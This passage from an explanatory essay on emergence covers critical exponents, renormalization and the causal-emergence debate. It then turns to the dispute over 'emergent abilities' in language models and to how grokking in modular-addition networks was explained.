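The same exponent describes fluids. Carbon dioxide under pressure can exist as a liquid and a vapour side by side, but the difference in their densities shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at 31 °C. Manganese fluoride, a magnetic crystal, loses its magnetic order at about −206 °C. The two substances have little in common, yet experimenters have measured exponents close to 0.33 for both.

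Physicists call this agreement universality. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the kind of order parameter, but not on which atoms are involved, as long as the forces between them are short-range. For example, spins that can point in any direction in space have an exponent of about 0.37.

Universality therefore lets a physicist predict an exponent for a material that nobody has measured. Mean-field theory, an older approach, treats each spin as if it responded to the average of all the others. It predicts an exponent of 0.5, so the magnetization should shrink by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.1, a difference that experiments can easily detect. Someone who knew only that magnetism and boiling are both "emergent" would have no reason to expect them to share an exponent, or to expect that exponent to be 0.326.

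### Renormalization

The American physicist Kenneth Wilson explained universality in the early 1970s with a method called renormalization, building on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. At each step, physicists replace a system with a coarser version of itself and work out what rule the coarser version follows.

The single line of spins gives the simplest example. Suppose it is cold enough that each spin has an 88 per cent chance of matching the next one. Now remove every second spin. Two of the remaining neighbours match if both of the old links between them matched, or if neither did:

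0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79.

The remaining spins form another line of the same kind, but neighbours match less often, as if the line were hotter. Repeating the step lowers the chance of a match to 67 per cent, then 56, then 51. Spins that match half the time are independent, so from far enough away the line looks disordered. Starting with a 99 per cent chance only delays this by a few steps. This is another way to see why the line never magnetizes.

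In a square grid, a similar step might replace each block of nine spins with one spin that points the way the majority did. Below the critical temperature, repeating this step makes the grid more uniform, because each replacement removes the block's minority spins. Above that temperature, the grid becomes more random. Exactly at the critical temperature, the grid has the same statistical pattern at every scale.

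Different magnets and fluids have different forces between their particles. When each is at its critical temperature, most of these differences shrink with every step, and the systems approach the same pattern. The exponents depend on how quickly a system that is slightly too warm or too cold moves away from that pattern, so all these systems have the same exponents.

### Fluids and effective theories

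Coarse-graining is much older than renormalization. A glass holding 250 grams of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and simulating them all would take six numbers for each, three for position and three for momentum. As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, fluid dynamics leaves out the molecules and uses bulk properties such as pressure. It is an effective theory, meaning that it uses coarse-grained variables and works without reference to the lower level.

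An engineer can use this theory to predict when water in a pipe will flow smoothly. The engineer multiplies the water's speed by the width of the pipe and divides by the water's viscosity (its resistance to flowing, adjusted for density). Flow in a pipe usually stays smooth while the result, called the Reynolds number, is below about 2,000. For water in a pipe two centimetres wide, that means speeds up to about 10 centimetres per second. Air in the same pipe should behave the same way at 15 times the speed, because its adjusted viscosity is about 15 times as high and the prediction depends on nothing else about the molecules.

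The theory has limits. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, an air molecule typically travels more than 10 centimetres before it hits another, so engineers can't treat the air around a small object there as a continuous fluid.

Most ways of summarizing a system don't give an effective theory, but some do. Suppose there are 100 coins on a table, and every minute someone picks one at random and turns it over. If 60 coins show heads, there is a 60 per cent chance that the next count will be 59 and a 40 per cent chance that it will be 61. Knowing which coins show heads would not improve this prediction, even though a full record of the coins takes 100 bits and the number of heads contains only about 4.4 bits on average.

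If we record only whether heads are in the majority, however, we lose information we need to predict the next turn. Heads have a majority with either 51 or 90 coins, but only with 51 could they lose it on the next turn. Mathematicians call a grouping that keeps enough information "lumpable". *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that a grouping chosen without special care won't be lumpable, so the claim that a particular summary works can be false.

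### Causal emergence

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a coarse description can do better than a detailed one. The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed a theory for this, called causal emergence, in 2013. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey by Yuan and colleagues, gives a small example with four states. When the system is in any of the first three, it is equally likely to stay there or move to either of the other two. When it is in the fourth, it always stays there.

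Hoel's measure, effective information, is how much the present state tells us about the next one if we set the system to each state equally often. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Before we know the present state, the next could be any of the four with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the system is in one of the first three, 1.585 bits of uncertainty remain, and if it is in the fourth, none do. The effective information is therefore

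2 − (¾ × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we merge the first three states into one, the system has two states and always stays in the one it is in. If we set it to each state equally often, knowing the present state removes all the uncertainty about the next, which is 1 bit. So the coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one. The gap widens as the merged group grows. With seven states in the group instead of three, the detailed description has only about 0.54 bits, while the coarse one still has 1.

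Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, concluded that causal relationships can be more powerful at a higher level than at a lower one. He compared this to sending messages over a noisy line. A sender who uses only signals that the receiver can easily tell apart gets more information through than one who uses every possible signal equally often. If he was right that the difference between the levels is one of causal power, that would be an answer to Kim's argument that only the lower level causes anything.

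### Extra power or a different calculation?

In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain comes from using different probabilities in the two calculations. If we choose each of the four states a quarter of the time, we choose the merged state three-quarters of the time, but in his second calculation Hoel chooses it only half the time. The gain disappears when the probabilities match at both levels.

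| How often we choose each state | Detailed level | Merged level |
|---|---|---|
| Four states equally often, so the merged state ¾ of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Merged state half the time, so each of its three states ⅙ of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Hoel's method, equally often at each level separately | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Aaronson added that matching probabilities could never favour the coarse description, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one. He didn't deny that higher-level causes exist. He said that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that this explanation is compatible with his nose consisting of particles.

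Hoel has since defended choosing states equally often at each level. Otherwise, he argues, judging how a light switch affects a bulb would mean weighting each by its number of atoms. This is a fair point about how people use switches and which choices we want to compare, but it doesn't show that the switch can do anything its atoms can't.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) found a different problem in *Causal Emergence*. Setting a system to a merged state can be ambiguous. In the four-state example, it doesn't matter which of the three original states we pick, because they behave alike. But Hoel also merged states that behave differently. The effect then depends on which one we set, and his method averages over them.

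In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) argued that Hoel's measure identifies better causal explanations, not new causal powers, since only our description of the system has changed. Anyone who acts on the merged state also acts on one of the original states. Dewhurst still thought scientists could use the measure to find out when a coarse description would help them most. This view seems right, and it makes causal emergence a tool for choosing descriptions rather than a counterexample to Kim.

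### Newer measures

Hoel and his colleagues have answered some of these criticisms. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) reports finding causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation, so the effect doesn't depend on effective information alone. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), Hoel acknowledges that the original theory relied too heavily on choosing states equally often, and introduces a second version that he says does not.

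The new version scores how reliably each state leads to a particular next state and how few other states lead there. In the four-state example, even with Aaronson's matching probabilities, one form of the score rises from about 0.41 to 0.81 after the merger. But this form is the information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. The information is 0.81 bits at both levels, so the score doubles only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. The new measure therefore avoids Aaronson's objection about probabilities, but a critic can still say that it measures how efficiently a description uses its states.

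Hoel replies that prediction and causation are different. We could predict a thermostat's reading from the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room, but that exact arrangement wasn't necessary for a reading of 20 °C, because many others would have produced it. The room's temperature was necessary, which is a good reason to cite it as the cause of the reading. Hoel agrees that the temperature is reducible to the particles, so his disagreement with Aaronson is now mostly about what should count as causation.

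The second version also examines intermediate levels, whereas the first picked out only the best level. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended this to every possible grouping of a system's states. A system with four states has 15 such groupings, and one with eight has 4,140. They found that usually only a few groupings contribute anything, and they could design systems with a chosen amount of emergence at chosen levels.

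*Greater than the parts* (2022) instead measures information about a system's future that its parts don't provide separately. For example, suppose two people repeatedly toss a coin each, and redo any round that changes whether the number of heads is odd or even. We can't predict from either coin alone whether the next number of heads will be odd, but we can from both together.

Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask whether a higher level is closed, meaning that lower-level details make no further difference to what happens there, just as a program runs the same way on different computers. Hoel objects that this shows only that a coarse description is valid, not that it contributes anything. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's original theory as a special case and adds a second requirement, that the coarse state should allow a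 good guess at the detailed one. In the four-state example, the merged system's future can be predicted perfectly from its present state, but someone who knows that it is in the merged state has only a one-in-three chance of guessing the original state.

### Whether the shared name helps

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all the physics in this section, since he didn't object to saying that something "emerges from" a specific model. The rule for each spin explains why a magnet loses its magnetization, and renormalization explains why fluids share the magnet's exponent. Neither explanation needs the word "emergent", and Anderson's article never uses it.

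A defender can answer that the word names a subject, as "chemistry" does. Saying "It's chemistry" doesn't explain rust, but the name still helps people find methods that have worked on similar problems. McKenzie describes many cases of this. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which simplified nerve cells, each on or off, influence one another much as Ising spins do. Neuroscientists resisted it at first. Physicists then used methods developed for disordered magnets to calculate that a network of 1,000 such cells can store about 138 random patterns before its memory fails.

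This is good evidence that the methods are worth sharing, but weaker evidence that the word "emergence" is useful. Hopfield needed to notice that his cells resembled spins, and "Ising model" describes that resemblance much more precisely than "emergence" does. The word might have made physicists more willing to look at brains, but it is hard to know whether they would have done so without it.

People also use the word "emergence" for many things that the methods don't cover. McKenzie calls a property emergent if a system of many interacting parts has it and the individual parts don't. This answers Yudkowsky's request for something that isn't emergent, because the mass and volume of a gold bar are properties that each of its atoms also has. Yet McKenzie also includes literary genres, and says that emergence is central to problems such as poverty and mental illness. He suggests that the uses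 of the word may share only a family resemblance, like the many things people call games. Nobody has found a critical exponent for poverty, as physicists have for magnets, and a reader who has just learned how well physicists understand magnets could easily overestimate how much can be learned about poverty from calling it emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues are stricter, and would call something emergent only if one can still make predictions from a coarse-grained, compressed description of it. By that standard, an economist who calls a recession emergent should be able to say which few variables to follow, such as unemployment and interest rates, and how well those variables forecast the next recession.

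## "Emergent abilities" of language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph against model size, scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply.

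The best-known example is a test of OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 models on adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, credit these figures to an earlier paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who contrasted them with the smooth fall in the loss.

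Another early case shows how scores that stay flat as models grow could mislead people. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or its training to predict the next token might be at fault, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, and it did better than guessing without any such change.

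### A curve and its cause

"Three-digit addition was emergent in GPT-3" can be a description of the scores. Anyone can check it by testing the models, and it would be false if the scores had risen steadily. But the word can also be used to explain the scores, as in "The big model can add because the ability emerged at scale". This explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Replacing "emerged" with "appeared" loses nothing, and the sentence doesn't explain why addition should appear at 175 billion parameters and not at 20 billion.

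Wei and colleagues mostly used "emergence" as a description. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations, and offered some guesses. A problem that takes ten steps in sequence might need a model with at least about ten layers, since each layer works on the output of the one before. A model that answers factual questions needs enough parameters to store the facts. They also suggested that a strict way of scoring answers could make gradual progress look sudden, and this suggestion became the main subject of the dispute.

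### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the researchers' choice of score. They began with the smooth fall in the loss. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to the right token, the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of *p*, so

p = e^(−loss).

As the loss falls smoothly, *p* rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the examiner accepts it only if all five are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*⁵. If the examiner instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is 5 × (1 − *p*).

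| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, while the share of fully correct answers is close to zero in the first row and above three-quarters in the last. A weaker model with *p* at 0.2 would get a whole answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. The rise is later and steeper for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model with *p* at 0.8 would get only about 1 per cent of answers fully correct.

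Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

We can use the same formula to estimate per-token accuracy from GPT-3's addition scores. If every sum had three tokens, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting each token right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. The second model was about twice the size of the first, and the third was 13 times the size of the second. Per-token accuracy therefore rose at a rate of about 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and about 44 between the second and third, so by this measure progress slowed a little. The calculation is rough, because some sums have four digits and one token can cover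 several digits, but it shows how much of this famous jump could be due to the scoring.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers, accuracy on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

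Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Researchers had claimed emergent abilities under only 4 of its 39 preferred scores, and over 92 per cent of the claims used either an exact match with the right answer or the multiple-choice score described above. That percentage is limited evidence that these scores cause the jumps, because a score that many tests use will turn up in many claims whether or not it causes jumps. Rescoring the same answers provides better evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, using a score that depends on the probability given to each option, the jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues note that this check covered only three tasks.

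Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced new "emergent abilities" in networks that process images. Nobody had reported sudden gains in these networks, but choosing an all-or-nothing score made their results jump.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Someone using the model for accounts needs the whole number right. A jump in usefulness can therefore be real even if the skill behind it improves smoothly. Berti and colleagues also point to a few tasks, including translation from French to English, where Wei and colleagues found sharp rises even with partial credit.

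### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

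Scores on eight of these sets improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Du and colleagues saw the same change in the examination results when they measured the probability a model gave to the right option, so the multiple-choice score couldn't have caused it.

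They also explained why a smooth curve can be misleading. The partial-credit score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA is called the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a quarter scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that is always certain but guesses at random gets a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. It could halve that to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below 2.2. A smooth improvement in this score therefore doesn't prove that an ability is growing smoothly.

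The results count against defining emergence by size. Small models trained on more text can reach the same loss as large ones. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, partly because it was trained on more text. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much simpler models, most of which began to recall earlier sequences at nearly the same loss whatever their size.

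However, the 2.2 threshold applies only to models trained on similar text that is split into tokens in the same way. Du and colleagues suggested that the four late sets were harder, but they didn't explain why the threshold was 2.2. They had found a better variable for locating the bend, but the cause of the bend was still unknown.

### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine random choices such as a model's starting parameters. The models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed almost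 completely. Larger models succeeded more often.

Suppose successful models get 90 per cent of answers right and failed models get none. At three increasing sizes, the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 per cent, so the average score rises evenly from 18 to 45 to 72. A laboratory that trains one model at each size will see scores of 0 or 90 instead of these averages. About 64 per cent of the time, it will see a single jump from 0 to 90, at either the second size or the third, and might conclude that the ability requires a model of that size.

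Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a real minimum size, since no single-layer model could add the longer numbers. But some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

They then took a language model with 500 million parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset its last part in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news articles mixed with examination questions. With 5 per cent examination questions, most versions scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all did about as well as guessing or better. Another Alibaba model, three times as large, consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent.

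This experiment is weaker evidence about large models trained from scratch. Most of the models that failed hadn't learned to give an answer in the required form, so the split between success and failure partly reflected their ability to follow a format rather than their knowledge. The experiment still shows why a single curve is poor evidence that an ability requires a model of a particular size.

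### A jump that the loss also shows

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharp change that doesn't depend on strict scoring. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. Small models remembered almost none of these facts, but above a certain model size the share remembered rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The change also appeared in the loss on the biographies.

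More training barely helped the small models. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorized almost nothing from them.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited room and takes whatever is worth most for its size. Training reduces a model's average loss over all its predictions. If only a tenth of the text consists of biographies, learning them helps with only a tenth of the predictions, so a small model lowers its loss more by using its capacity for the common patterns of web text. Once a model is large enough to learn the most useful of those patterns, using extra capacity for the biographies lowers the loss more. The invented facts are all equally common, so they become worth learning at the same model size.

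This explanation involves quantities that we can change. If the biographies make up a larger share of the text, a smaller model should start to remember them, and this is what happened. Gu and colleagues also predicted that the share needed would follow a simple power law in model size, and confirmed this for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia. A change can therefore be both sharp and predictable, although Schaeffer and colleagues had treated emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable by definition.

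Some facts appear much more often than others in ordinary text. A growing model would probably learn these facts at different sizes, so its total knowledge could rise smoothly even if it learned each fact suddenly.

### Thousands of models at once

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang looked for jumps in a much larger group of models in 2025, using public test results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp rise with model size. Scores followed gradual, sometimes wavy curves, and the gains became unreliable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one.

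This is good evidence that size alone doesn't produce a sudden improvement on these tests across the field. It is weaker evidence against jumps in individual models. Many developers trained the models, using different text and methods, so any jumps could have happened at different sizes and disappeared in the average. Averaging also hid the jumps in the experiments with random seeds.

Averages can also hide changes within one model. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's works, one character at a time. They found that its output changed from fragments to recognizable words early in training, but this change was not visible in the overall loss.

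### Looking for a change inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides of this dispute relied on the wrong evidence. They count an ability as emergent only if a coarse-grained description of what happens inside the network can predict the model's behaviour without reference to individual parameters. By this standard, a sudden rise in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program may go from useless to working perfectly when someone writes its last line, but nobody would call that emergence.

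Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complex, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form a quartz crystal that generates a voltage under pressure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts take in structure from a complex environment, as in brains and economies. Language models belong in the second group because training adjusts their parameters to fit an enormous amount of human writing. A model might therefore have learned an ability piece by piece from the text, so an observer can't tell from test scores whether the network has found a simpler way to organize what it learned.

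Krakauer and colleagues give a promising example that involves no increase in size. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found signs that it represented the state of the board. Such a representation would be a compressed summary of a long list of moves. But a later study described the network's method as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also thought there was only weak evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, so they left the case undecided.

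One objection to their standard is that it addresses a different question. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by a curve, and someone who accepts that GPT-3's addition wasn't emergent in the stricter sense still wants to know why the curve bends. The standard also means that people can't call something emergent until they have a good theory of it. Superconductivity went unexplained for decades, and it would be odd to say that it became emergent only when someone found the right description.

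Krakauer and colleagues also need some way to decide when a network's internal summary is compressed enough to count as emergence. They accept ant trails and flocks of birds as emergent even though evolution shaped the animals, so learning from an environment doesn't rule emergence out. They list five kinds of evidence but set no minimum for any of them.

Their standard is still useful as a research question. Berti and colleagues turn it into three checks: whether a small part of the network tracks the ability, whether changing that part changes the behaviour, and whether researchers can then ignore the remaining details. They write that no one has run these checks on most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues.

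*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to passing the first two for some simple abilities. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten models of each size, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The ability appeared suddenly and at different times in different models, though usually earlier in the larger ones.

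Just before the ability appeared, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Just afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token the model needed to copy. The researchers then ran the earlier version of a model with the later version's attention patterns in up to 16 heads. This recovered most of the missing ability, although they left the rest of the model unchanged.

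They also studied why models learn such patterns suddenly. In artificial tasks, the right pattern was hard to find when the text was long and only a few positions in it mattered. Adding a bias towards those positions made learning smooth and almost immediate. This gives a mechanism for some sudden abilities in small models and lets researchers make an ability appear sooner. It doesn't yet show that the same mechanism explains arithmetic in GPT-3, or that the attention patterns fully describe how the models do the task.

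Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes nearly the opposite view to Krakauer and colleagues. He argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because they come from many simple units interacting in ways that nobody can trace. He wants researchers to study the internal changes that produce new abilities, even though he describes emergent phenomena in general as "brute empirical facts", which sounds like a reason to stop looking for explanations. His claim that predicting when a network will gain an ability is practically impossible is easier to test.

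### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasting from small models is difficult when they all score zero, because their scores show no trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) solved this by showing models part of a worked solution to each of a set of mathematical word problems, either the beginning or a version with some of the words hidden. With enough of this help, even weak models got some answers right. Scores rose smoothly as the models received more help, and increasing the help had much the same effect as increasing the size of the model.

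The researchers fitted one curve to both variables and used it to predict a large model's score without hints. For their most precise forecast, they used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. They predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The usual method, which uses only scores without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints reduced the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

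This counts against the idea that such abilities are unpredictable in principle. Wei and colleagues had claimed only that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, which is still a fair description when the models get no hints. The new method requires an existing test for the ability and solutions to the test's problems, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

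Language models are trained in stages, and the later stages make their accuracy harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control how they train the models, but that further training on instructions and human preferences can change it substantially, even if the computation used for the first stage stays the same. A forecast for a model after its first stage of training may therefore be wrong for the chatbot a company builds from it.

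### Whether the word stopped inquiry

Some people seem to have treated "emergent" as a semantic stopsign, taking it as a reason not to try forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that many read the term as evidence that nobody could forecast these abilities, though it also describes work from 2024 that forecast them by giving small models extra training on a task.

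In the field as a whole, the word prompted more research. McKenzie reports that other papers cited the one by Wei and colleagues more than 5,500 times in four years. Citations alone could just show that the word was fashionable, but many of the researchers who objected to it ran new experiments, in which they changed how models were scored, retrained them with different seeds and looked inside them. This research continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, devotes part of its discussion to detecting sudden changes, finding early signs of them and explaining why they happen.

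Wei and colleagues deserve much of the credit because they published curves that others could redraw and said that they didn't know why the curves bent. The term "sudden abilities" might have worked as well, and would have caused less confusion about definitions. GPT-3's three-digit addition is emergent if "emergent" means that small models nearly always failed and a large one usually succeeded. It may not be emergent if the word requires a jump that remains when the scoring method changes. Nobody can say whether it meets the standard of Krakauer and colleagues until someone works out how GPT-3 added.

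## Machine-learning phenomena named first and explained later

The abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. Other sudden changes happen inside a single model as it trains. Researchers can save copies of the model during training and examine how they work, which has helped explain what some of the field's terms refer to. Researchers named "grokking" and "in-context learning" before anyone could explain either, and later found parts of the mechanisms. "Internal covariate shift" was meant as an explanation from the start, but an experiment contradicted it. "Emergent misalignment", a term from 2025, is only partly explained.

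### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of all possible division problems on a "clock" with 97 numbers. It got nearly all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the problems it hadn't seen, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and got nearly all of them right only around step 1,000,000.

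"Grok" is a Martian word for understanding something completely in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). "The network finally grokked division" explains no more than a dormitive virtue would. But Power and colleagues used the word to name the late improvement, and then measured what affected the delay. They trained networks on 25 to 30 per cent of the problems in a task about combining rearrangements of five objects. Each percentage point they removed lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it five to eight times as long. They also found that weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other changes they tried.

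They also had a clue to the mechanism. When they plotted how a network trained on addition represented its numbers, the numbers sometimes lay in a ring, but the researchers didn't work out what the network did with the ring.

One early guess was that training moves at random among the many solutions that fit the training problems until it reaches one that also solves the other problems. If so, nothing useful should build up during the long delay.

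### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tested this by working out how a network adds on a clock with 113 numbers. The network was a transformer, like present-day language models, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network adds by turning around a circle. Suppose each number from 0 to 112 has its own place on the circle, about 3.19 degrees after the one before. Then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. This is the right answer, because 100 plus 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113.

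The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. It then works in three steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine for each of the two numbers.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

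A single circle would leave neighbouring answers almost tied, since the cosine of 3.19 degrees is 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are 14 times as far apart around the circle, or about 45 degrees. This separates neighbours but nearly ties answers that are 8 apart, because eight such steps almost complete a full turn. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies and added up the scores. The table shows the effect of adding the scores if all five frequencies count equally.

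| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 41 | Frequency 42 | Frequency 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Finding waves in a network doesn't prove that it uses them, so Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 possible frequencies from its output, one at a time. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, and removing any of the others did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise.

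The researchers repeated the test on four more networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each network used its own set of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of only 4.73, so the damaged networks were assigning high probability to wrong answers.

In a stricter test on the first network, they replaced the output of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from formulas that each used only the cosines and sines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent, and accuracy didn't change.

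### Progress before the jump

Once they knew which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues could go back to the saved copies of the network and measure two things that ordinary test scores don't show: how well it did with only those five frequencies, and how well it did on its training problems without them.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers, and removing the five frequencies made no difference. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary scores hardly changed, but removing the frequencies lowered performance more and more, even on problems it had already memorized. The network was gradually switching to the general method. Test scores jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the timing to these remnants, which had acted as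 noise that spoiled the general method's answers to new problems.

This is strong evidence against random wandering, at least in these networks. Strict scoring can't explain the jump either, because the loss on unseen problems, which reflects partial progress, also dropped sharply.

### How far the explanation extends

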